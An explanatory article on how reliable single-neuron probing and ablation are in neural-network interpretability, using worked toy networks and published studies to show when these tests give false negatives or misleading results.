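# Single-neuron probing and ablation: how reliable they are, and when they understate what a network computes

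## Neurons, directions and what a probe or an ablation can show

Single-neuron probing and single-neuron ablation are methods for finding out what a neural network has learned. In probing, a researcher checks whether one neuron's activity predicts some property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. In ablation, the researcher overwrites that activity with an uninformative value and measures how much the output changes. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate the inner computations of neural networks into algorithms that people can follow. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey, divides the field's methods into those that only observe a network, such as probing, and those that intervene in it, such as ablation.

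A single-neuron probe or ablation can give a negative result even when the network performs the computation being tested for. How this happens depends on what a neuron is and what each test measures.

### Neurons and the residual stream

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the layer's activity on that input. A list of *n* numbers is a vector, or equivalently a point in a space with *n* dimensions.

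Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer takes it as input and adds its output back, so at any depth it is the sum of that encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately and hold about two thirds of a model's parameters.

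Leaving attention aside, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write one MLP layer in a form equivalent to these two equations:

$$h = \sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(x) + b_{\text{in}}\big)$$

$$x' = x + W_{\text{out}}\,h + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream before the layer, $x'$ is the residual stream after it, $\gamma$ is a normalisation step, and the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned. The function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one entry $h_i$ of the vector $h$, taken just after $\sigma$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ determines what the neuron responds to, and the neuron adds column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual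 stream has dimensions.

Results depend on where in the layer one reads the neurons. Many newer models use a gated MLP layer, which multiplies two such vectors entry by entry, and a neuron is then an entry of the product, just before $W_{\text{out}}$. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared these entries with the coordinates of the layer's output, just after $W_{\text{out}}$, which earlier studies had used as their "neurons". On a grammar task in Llama 3.1 8B, they needed about 100 times fewer units to account for the behaviour when they read before $W_{\text{out}}$.

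The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense. No function acts on the stream entry by entry, so rotating it, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In theory, its individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning. In practice, they are not quite arbitrary, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally attributed to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

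### Directions, subspaces and bases

A direction in a layer's activity is a vector $d$ with one entry per neuron, usually scaled to length one. To read the activity along $d$ is to take the dot product

$$d \cdot h = d_1h_1 + d_2h_2 + \dots + d_nh_n,$$

a single number that mixes the neurons in fixed proportions. A neuron is the special case in which $d$ has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in position $i$, so that $d \cdot h = h_i$. Anyone who tests neurons one at a time is therefore reading along *n* directions out of infinitely many.

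A subspace is the set of all combinations of one or more chosen directions. A basis is a set of *n* directions, none of them a combination of the others, so every activity vector can be written as a combination of them in exactly one way. The neurons form one basis, and rotating it gives another. The rotation loses no information, because rotating back restores the original numbers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features, each on its own neuron. After a 45-degree rotation, both neurons respond to both features, although the layer carries the same information as before.

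### A probe and an ablation on four neurons

A very small network is enough to show both tests at work. Suppose it takes two inputs, *s* and *t*, each 0 or 1, and has to report whether they differ. Its one hidden layer has four neurons, two of which are copies:

$$h_1 = h_3 = \text{ReLU}(s - t), \qquad h_2 = h_4 = \text{ReLU}(t - s)$$

The output is $y = h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4$, and the network answers "different" whenever $y$ exceeds 0.5.

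| *s*, *t* | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | different |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | different |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activity:

$$\hat{z} = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

The sigmoid converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records $h$ for each, fits $w$ and $b$ so that the predictions match the labels, and scores the probe on held-out examples. Fitting the probe does not change the network. Since $w$ is a vector with one entry per neuron, fitting a probe means looking for a direction. Gurnee and colleagues call a probe *k*-sparse if it has at most *k* nonzero weights. A probe with *k* = 1 uses a single neuron, which the researcher must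 choose, usually by ranking the candidates.

An ablation replaces a neuron's activity with a constant *c*, typically zero or the neuron's average over a dataset, and compares some measure *m* of the network's behaviour before and after:

$$\Delta_i(x) = m(M, x) - m\big(M, x;\ \text{do}(h_i = c)\big)$$

*M* is the network and *x* now stands for the whole input. "Do" means that the researcher sets $h_i$ by hand and lets everything downstream run as usual. One can ablate a direction in the same way. If the replacement is zero and $d$ has length one, the researcher subtracts the component $(d \cdot h)\,d$ from the activity.

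### Encoded, used, explained

People often confuse three claims about a property. It is encoded in a layer if someone can recover it from the layer's activity. It is used if the network's output depends on it, and explained if someone knows the steps by which the network computes it and turns it into an output.

Probes provide evidence about whether a property is encoded, but the result depends on the kind of probe. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines encoding in terms of only the representation and the property, while decodability also depends on which family of readouts is allowed and how much error is tolerated. Whether the property is used depends on the model that acts on the representation. The paper also constructs a case in which a readout recovers a property, but setting that property to any value doesn't change the model's predictions.

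The four-neuron network, for example, encodes which input is larger but doesn't use that information. Reading along the direction (1, −1, 0, 0) gives $h_1 - h_2 = s - t$, whose sign shows which input is larger, so a probe for this property would succeed. But the output weights $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, so the answer doesn't depend on which input is larger.

Trained models show a similar mismatch between what probes can read and what affects the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports on a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. Probes read this attribute best at layer 8, but intervening on it there had no effect, and the same change in activity began to affect the output only near layer 36. The study used one model and 28 synthetic base conversations, so the layer numbers may not generalize. The reverse can also happen. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice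 Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision transformers trained to count objects, swapping middle-layer activity between images flipped the model's prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count from that activity.

Ablation gives evidence about whether a network uses the information a probe finds. In the best-known attempt to connect the two methods, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed a property from a model's representations by finding the directions along which linear probes could read it and projecting those directions out. They also removed the same number of random directions for comparison, because deleting part of a representation can do damage whatever it contains. According to the summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), ordinary probing accuracy did not correlate with how much the property mattered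 to the task.

Neither a probe nor an ablation establishes an explanation. A successful ablation shows that a part matters, but is compatible with many accounts of what the part does. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest requires the feature to be statistically present in the activity, a level near the top requires intervention on the feature, and the highest requires an account that predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. The highest level is a good criterion for "explained".

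### Three ways to get a false negative

A single-neuron test understates what a network computes when it gives a negative result for something that is present. This can happen with each of the three claims, and the four-neuron network provides an example of each case.

Single-neuron probes can miss a property that several neurons encode together. When each neuron is probed for whether the inputs differ, the best cut-off on $h_1$ identifies (1, 0) but cannot separate (0, 1) from the two cases with equal inputs. It classifies three of the four cases correctly, where guessing gets two, and the other neurons do no better. A 2-sparse probe on $h_1$ and $h_2$ classifies all four correctly. The gap can grow with more neurons. If a weighted sum of neurons reproduces a property exactly, at least one of them must correlate with it, but when the property is spread evenly over *n* uncorrelated neurons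 of equal variance, each accounts for only 1/*n* of the property's variance. With a thousand neurons, that is 0.1%, which would be easy to dismiss as noise.

A probe over the whole layer can miss features too. Shi and colleagues give an example in which no linear readout recovers more than half the variance of a feature that a simple nonlinear one recovers almost perfectly. The choice of labels can also lower a probe's accuracy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black or white" on each square reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine or yours", accuracy rose to 99 percent.

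Ablating one neuron at a time can miss a neuron's causal role. Setting $h_1$ to zero lowers the output on the input (1, 0) from 2 to 1, which is still above 0.5, so the answer remains correct. Ablating any other single neuron also leaves the answers correct, so a researcher who counted correct answers would conclude that none of the four matters. But the network gets (1, 0) wrong if $h_1$ and $h_3$ are set to zero together, or if the direction proportional to (1, 0, 1, 0) is ablated. The miss depends partly on the measure, since a researcher who tracked the output *y* instead of the answer would have seen *y* halve.

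*A missed algorithm.* The network computes the distance between *s* and *t*, but a researcher who has got past both problems can still miss this. Suppose the researcher knows that $h_1$ responds to (1, 0), that $h_2$ responds to (0, 1), and that both matter along with their copies. These observations are all correct, but they also fit a lookup table that stores the two cases in which the answer is "different". The network outputs 8 for the inputs 7 and 3, and 0 for 7 and 7. A lookup table with those two entries would not produce either output. The researcher missed the algorithm by describing each neuron by the cases that switch it on instead of by the difference $s - t$.

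### Wrong directions and wrong descriptions

Researchers can misread a layer in two separate ways. They can read along the wrong directions, for example by probing single neurons for a property that only a combination of neurons carries. They can also read the right neuron but describe its response in the wrong terms. A neuron's response is a function of the input, and describing it requires writing that function as a combination of simpler ones, such as a list of individual cases or a sum of sine waves. The chosen set of simpler functions is the function basis. It is easy to confuse with a basis of the layer's activity, which specifies how to combine neurons rather than how to describe what any one of them does across inputs.

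For wrong directions, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, work through a tiny example. Their network computes "P and Q" from two inputs. Its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive, and it gets all four cases right. Does $h_1$ stand for P? To find out, run the network on P false and Q true, but insert the value that $h_1$ takes when both are true. If $h_1$ stood for P, the answer should become "true". The sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false", and the hypothesis fails. Rotate the hidden activity back by 20 degrees, run the same swap on the new coordinates, and every prediction comes out right. Geiger and colleagues call the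 original negative verdict spurious, since nothing had justified the choice of basis. (Their network is linear, so its hidden units are not neurons in the strict sense.)

A wrong function basis needs a different fix. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply whole numbers modulo 113 (to give the remainder after dividing their product by 113). He recorded each of the 512 MLP neurons on all pairs of inputs and checked whether its response was a regular wave, with more than 85 percent of its energy at a single frequency. With the inputs in their usual order, no neuron passed. When he reordered them by discrete logarithm (the power of 3 that equals the number modulo 113), 496 of the 512 passed. The neurons and their activity were the same in both tests, so searching for better directions in the layer would not have addressed the problem.

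### Why researchers start with neurons

The main reason to begin with neurons is that they come with the network. Other bases usually have to be learned, which takes computation, and Arora and colleagues point out that the popular learned ones only approximate the original activity and leave an error term that nobody can interpret. A neuron is an exact part of the model, and ablating it directly changes only that part. The nonlinearity also acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with neurons.

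How closely neurons and meaningful directions line up is an empirical question, and expectations have shifted. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues had theoretical reasons for optimism but found most MLP neurons much harder to form hypotheses about than they had hoped. Five years later, Arora and colleagues reproduced Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on the grammar task almost perfectly using only about 200 MLP neurons, holding the rest at their average values.

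## Finding neurons that predict a property

Pythia 6.9B, a language model from 2023, has 524,288 MLP neurons, too many to inspect by hand. Researchers can use sparse probing to choose which ones to study. They label some text for a property, then search for the few neurons whose activity predicts the labels.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that predict over 100 features in seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million parameters (12,288 neurons) to 6.9 billion. The features came from ten collections and included the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of source files, parts of speech, and facts about people such as their occupation. Even the largest model was less than a tenth the size of the leading models at the time.

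### From a property to a sparse probe

The researcher turns a property such as "this text is in French" into a yes-or-no label for each token or passage. A property with many values, such as the language of a text, becomes several yes-or-no properties.

The choice of negative examples determines what the probe tests. Suppose the property is "this is the name of a politician". If all the negatives are names of other people, a neuron that responds to anything political will score well. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person's name will score well, because few random tokens are names. Gurnee and colleagues therefore matched negatives to the property where they could. For the compound "high school", they used "high" followed by other words and "school" preceded by other words. For tokens in a numerator, they took half the negatives from denominators and half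 from random text.

The researcher then records each layer's activity on the text. If the label applies to a whole passage, the researcher usually averages each neuron's activity over it. This weakens the result, because a neuron that responds only to French nouns also has a high average on French text.

The remaining steps need two separate sets of examples. On the training set, the researcher ranks the neurons, keeps the top *k* as a set $S$, and fits a *k*-sparse probe to their activity. The researcher repeats this for a range of *k*, such as 256 down to 1, and scores every probe on the held-out set. Some properties never yield a small set. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects false statements, but sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90 percent. They suspected that even this probe was picking up the model's reaction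 to an unexpected completion, not falsehood as such. (Accuracy can rise with *k* for several reasons, superposition among them.)

### Rules for ranking neurons

One layer of Pythia 6.9B has 16,384 neurons, which form 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion triples. Nobody can try every combination, so researchers use simpler rules to score neurons.

The simplest is the difference of class means. If $h_{ij}$ is the activity of neuron *j* on example *i*, and $P$ and $N$ are the positive and negative examples, the score is

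$$s_j = \left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} h_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N} h_{ij}\right|.$$

Ranking neurons by the difference between their mean activations on two classes takes no training, but it ignores how much a neuron varies within each class. Suppose one neuron averages 12 on French and 10 on other text, with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 1 on French and 0 on other text, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first ranks higher, although the second separates the classes almost perfectly. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variation between classes by the variation within them.

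Another rule fits a probe to the whole layer and ranks neurons by the size of their weights. With several labels *z*, the score is the average over labels:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}|w_{zj}|$$

An L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$ to the training loss, pushes most weights to zero. Weights are hard to interpret when two neurons carry the same signal, because the fit may split the weight between them or give it all to one, which makes the other look irrelevant.

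The Gaussian probe comes from Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. It assumes that, for each label, the activity follows a multivariate normal distribution with mean $\mu_z$ and covariance $\Sigma_z$, and it predicts the label by Bayes' rule:

$$p(z \mid h_S) \propto p(z)\,\mathcal{N}\big(h_S;\ \mu_{z,S},\ \Sigma_{z,S}\big)$$

The researcher fits the model once and can then get the probe for any subset $S$ by deleting the other neurons' entries from $\mu_z$ and $\Sigma_z$. A greedy search starts with the best single neuron and keeps adding whichever neuron improves the prediction most. The method works badly when activity is far from normally distributed. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found that the probe's estimate of the available information sometimes fell as dimensions were added. Extra dimensions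 can't remove information, so the fall must come from the model's poor fit.

Mutual information makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

$$I(h_j; z) = \sum_{z}\int p(h_j, z)\,\log_2\frac{p(h_j, z)}{p(h_j)\,p(z)}\,dh_j$$

The mutual information between a neuron's activity and a balanced yes-or-no label ranges from 0 to 1 bit. It is high even for a neuron whose activity is moderate when the property is present and either very low or very high otherwise. A linear probe on that neuron alone cannot separate the two cases, because it has only one cut-off.

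Optimal sparse selection drops the ranking and searches for the best set directly. With labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, it solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(w\cdot h_i + b)\big) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to at most } k \text{ nonzero } w_j.$$

Searching for whole sets of neurons matters when neurons are useful only together. Suppose one neuron carries the property plus a large background signal, and another carries only the background. The second neuron doesn't predict the property by itself, so any rule that scores neurons one at a time ranks it last. But subtracting it from the first neuron recovers the property exactly.

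Gurnee and colleagues compared six ways of choosing neurons. They scored each method by its F1 at the best layer, averaged over models and features. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false positives and false negatives.

| Neurons chosen by | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
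| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Probe weights (L1) | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal selection | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The difference of means takes the least computation and does about as well as any other rule for choosing single neurons. But the comparison favours it somewhat, because Gurnee and colleagues had already used it to narrow each layer to 1,024 neurons, and to 50 for optimal selection. That filter would probably have removed the background neuron in the example above. In the random row, eight neurons reach 0.755, so a probe on eight selected neurons has to do much better than that to show that the selection helped.

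### Separating the classifier from the ranking

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticized how earlier studies had evaluated neuron rankings. Those studies ranked neurons with a probe, gave the top *k* back to the same probe, and used its accuracy to measure the quality of the ranking. But accuracy also depends on how good the probe is as a classifier.

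To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, an early transformer. The combinations covered nine languages, 13 attributes such as tense and gender, and layers 2, 7 and 12. (Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, not MLP neurons.) They ranked neurons by a linear probe's weights, by the Gaussian probe, and by their own method, Probeless, which uses differences between class means. They also reversed each ranking, so that the worst neurons came first, and added a random ranking. They then tested all seven rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier.

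In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random one, and the random one beat every reversed one, as hoped. The rest showed two other patterns. In the first, the Gaussian classifier, given enough neurons, did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its own best neurons. In the second, the Gaussian classifier failed quickly, sometimes scoring lower than always guessing the most common label, and the linear classifier beat it even with a random or reversed ranking. In both patterns, a researcher who compared only the accuracies would have credited the wrong ranking.

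The rankings carried information. In most combinations, a given classifier did best with the top-ranked neurons, worse with random ones and worst with the reversed order. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own when it used few neurons, but its own ranking was better when it used many.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Memorization explains part of the Gaussian classifier's success. If "the" always has the same part of speech, a classifier can learn to recognize the word and memorize its label without detecting any grammatical property.

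To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it the same in every context. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

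On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly, and a probe with a hidden layer tagged 97.3 percent correctly. On the control task, they scored 71.2 and 92.8 percent, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 points. Shrinking the second probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points while barely reducing its accuracy. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

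Antverg and Belinkov applied the measure to their own classifiers and found that the linear one was more selective in every combination once it had enough neurons. Many of the cases in which the Gaussian classifier did well with bad neurons involved part of speech, where memorizing common words such as pronouns helps a lot.

Low selectivity is ambiguous, though. The control assumes that the representation cannot already contain the answers to a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5 percent on a part-of-speech control, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The random tags depend only on the word's identity, which most language-model representations preserve, so a high control score partly reflects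 the representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that when selectivity is low, one cannot tell what the probe has exploited.

A good control preserves any shortcut in the dataset that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

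A probe on one neuron has only one weight and one cut-off, so it has almost no capacity to memorize a vocabulary, but its score can still be misleading for other reasons.

### Neurons that predict and neurons the model uses

Antverg and Belinkov's other complaint was that a probe finds neurons that encode an attribute, and the model may not use those neurons. To test use, they changed the top-ranked neurons and looked at which word the model then predicted. Setting neurons to zero did little: in layer 2, they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 without affecting the output. So they moved the activity from one label's average towards another's:

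$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big)$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is neuron *j*'s average activation over words with label *z*, and $\alpha_j$ is larger for higher-ranked neurons. A prediction counted as a success if it had the right word stem but a different value of the attribute, such as "made" for "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 neurons that Probeless ranked highest succeeded in 37 percent of predictions, while zeroing the same neurons never succeeded.

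The Gaussian ranking, which had chosen the best small sets for probing, came last here. For Spanish number in layer 12, Probeless reached a success rate of 40 percent with 80 neurons, the linear ranking 23 percent with 150, and the Gaussian ranking 16 percent with 140. But for English tense, the linear ranking succeeded slightly more often than Probeless, though with more neurons.

Probeless had an advantage in this test. It ranks neurons by the difference between class averages, and the intervention changes each neuron in proportion to that same difference, so it changed Probeless's top-ranked neurons the most. Probeless's lead may therefore reflect the size of the changes as well as the model's use of those neurons. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless. The Gaussian ranking did poorly in both models, which is enough to show that the most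 predictive neurons need not be the ones the model uses most. Gurnee and colleagues also followed up some of their probes with ablations, and found that ablating a French neuron mainly hurt predictions on French text.

### Precision, recall and rare properties

Accuracy hides which kind of mistake a neuron makes. Recall is the share of positive examples on which the neuron fires, and precision is the share of its firings that are on positive examples. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

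$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the property, or that it is polysemantic. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower. Gurnee and colleagues found both kinds among verb neurons in Pythia 6.9B. One fired on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Another fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives. Both fired in fairly regular patterns, but neither pattern matched the grammatical category being tested.

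Precision also depends on how common the property is in the test data. If a share $\pi$ of tokens has the property, and the neuron has recall $r$ and fires on a share $f$ of the other tokens, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A neuron with 95 percent recall that fires on 5 percent of negatives has 95 percent precision on balanced data. If the property occurs only once in 1,000 tokens, a million tokens contain 1,000 positives and 999,000 negatives. The neuron fires on 950 of the positives and 49,950 of the negatives, so its precision is 950 out of 50,900, or about 2 percent. For at least half its firings to be correct, it would have to fire on no more than about one in 1,000 negatives.

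Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 score above 0.95 on a balanced test of title tokens against random non-title tokens, but titles accounted for less than half of all its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which barely affected the score because they are rare among random non-title tokens. The neuron probably responds to both titles and headings.

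### The best of half a million neurons

When a search covers many neurons, some can score well by chance. Suppose that each of the 524,288 neurons in Pythia 6.9B is on or off at random, independently of the property and of the other neurons. The researcher has 100 examples, half of them positive, and may count either "on" or "off" as a sign of the property. The chance that a given neuron classifies at least 74 examples correctly is about 1.7 in a million. On average, 0.87 of the 524,288 neurons would do so, so the best neuron will typically score about 74 percent, but it would score about 50 percent on new examples.

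More data reduces the problem, but with 1,000 examples the best useless neuron still scores about 58 percent. Real neurons are correlated, which lowers the effective number of attempts, but fitting a separate cut-off for each neuron raises the best score again. Researchers should therefore fix everything they choose by looking at scores, including the neuron, the cut-off, *k* and the layer, before the final test. Gurnee and colleagues chose neurons on training data but reported the held-out score of the best layer. Choosing among at most 32 layers probably adds only a very small bias. Shuffling the labels and repeating the entire search, including the ranking, shows what score luck alone would give.

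Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, build a correction for this into the search itself. They studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, on four hospital tasks, and compared each of 2,304 encoder coordinates with each diagnostic category by mutual information. For a neuron and a concept, they computed

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log(\text{share of neurons at least as informative about the concept}),$$

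and then divided this by the sum of the neuron's surprisals over all the concepts, to measure how far it prefers that one. (They call the ratio selectivity too, but it has nothing to do with control tasks.) They corrected the resulting p-values for the number of neurons and concepts.

The best pair passed the test in two of the four tasks. In one of the other two, the chosen neuron was the most informative of all 2,304 about transport accidents, yet its corrected p-value was 1.00. Some neuron must rank first for every concept, so a top rank is not evidence of a real association. The highest preference among the best pairs was 0.73 out of 1, for congenital malformations, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no neuron devoted to a single concept. The two positive results are tentative because the test assumes independent scores, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

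### Top-activating examples and written descriptions

Researchers also often work in the other direction, picking a neuron, looking at the texts that activate it most, and guessing what it detects. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this can mislead because the apparent meaning can change with the dataset. The Quora questions that most activated coordinate 221 of BERT's final layer asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described events on particular dates, and the top sentences from novels included descriptions of people taking out documents and business cards.

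Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets that most activated a coordinate, against 14 percent of random sets. Random directions in the same layer produced patterns 82 percent of the time, so the result for coordinates is not good evidence that individual neurons are meaningful. Across four datasets, each coordinate had on average 2.5 distinct patterns. Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's representation, and each dataset occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble each other within a dataset and differ between datasets.

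These coordinates come from the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect neurons to do better than random directions. But MLP neurons can produce the same illusion. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia 70M that responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". When they searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those 20 would have called it a German neuron. Averaging a neuron's activity for each token in the vocabulary gives a more representative view of what it responds to. This showed that neurons which had seemed to detect athletes in particular sports responded to the sports in general, except for the hockey neuron, which appeared to respond to Canada.

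Language models now write many of these descriptions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the methods. Most show a model texts that activate a neuron and ask for a summary. Researchers usually test the summary by giving it to another model, which predicts the neuron's activity on new text. In the best-known attempt, from 2023, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, but only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1. A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron may have no simple description, the summary may be too vague, or the second model may have predicted poorly. Later studies in the survey also change the neuron's activity and check whether the output changes as the description implies.

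## Ablating neurons and interpreting small effects

A probe can find a neuron that predicts whether a text is in French, but showing whether the model relies on that neuron requires an ablation. Most single-neuron ablations change the output very little. The neuron may be unimportant, but a small effect can also result from how the researcher ran the ablation or from what the rest of the network does.

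### Setting up an ablation

The researcher first chooses a replacement value. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0 on every input, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference dataset. Resample ablation inserts the value the neuron had on another input, usually a random one. The researcher can also pick this input deliberately, which makes the ablation a swap. For example, to test a neuron that seems to detect true statements, the researcher can run the model on "Paris is in France" but insert the neuron's value from "Paris is in Italy".

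Researchers also have to choose how to measure the effect of an ablation. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can check whether the top token is still correct, or measure the correct token's logit, its probability, or its lead over a rival token. On ordinary text, they usually measure the loss, the average of −log(probability of the actual next token).

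The same ablation can change one of these measures and leave another unchanged. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and an ablation cuts the correct token's logit lead from 5 to 1. The probability of the correct token falls from 99 to 73 percent, but accuracy doesn't change because the model still picks that token. If a neuron raises both logits equally, ablating it doesn't change the lead, so measuring only the lead would miss the neuron's effect.

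The last choice is a control. Researchers often ablate the same number of random units for comparison. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, reports that removing about 13 particular components changed a small language model's prediction, while removing 13 random ones did not. (The components were MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads.)

A within-input control gives more specific evidence than a comparison across inputs. The researcher ablates the neuron on one input and measures two outputs, one that the neuron should affect and one that it should not. The neuron is equally active for both, so a difference between the two effects reflects what the neuron does. Comparing different inputs is weaker evidence because the neuron may be active on only some of them. For example, a neuron that activates on French text is already close to zero on English text, so setting it to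 zero there would barely change the loss, even if the neuron did something quite general whenever it was active.

### How far each replacement moves a neuron

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacement values on one scale. They studied how four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted. Let $a$ be a neuron's activity on the statement in front of the model, and $a'$ its activity on the other statement of the pair. The midpoint and the contrast are

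$$m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a,$$

and replacing the neuron's activity with a value *v* amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its two natural values, where its activity favours neither statement, and a dose of −1 is a full swap to the other value. Doses above 1 or below −1 push the neuron outside the range between those values.

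Take a neuron whose activity is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one:

| Replacement | Value inserted | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | 4 or 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 5 |

Zero ablation distorts this neuron's signal instead of removing it. On the true statement, it pushes the neuron past its value for "false", five times as far from the midpoint as a swap would. On the false statement, it makes the original signal five times as large. Later layers then receive a value that may never have occurred in training, so a large change in the output could come from the unusual value rather than from the loss of information.

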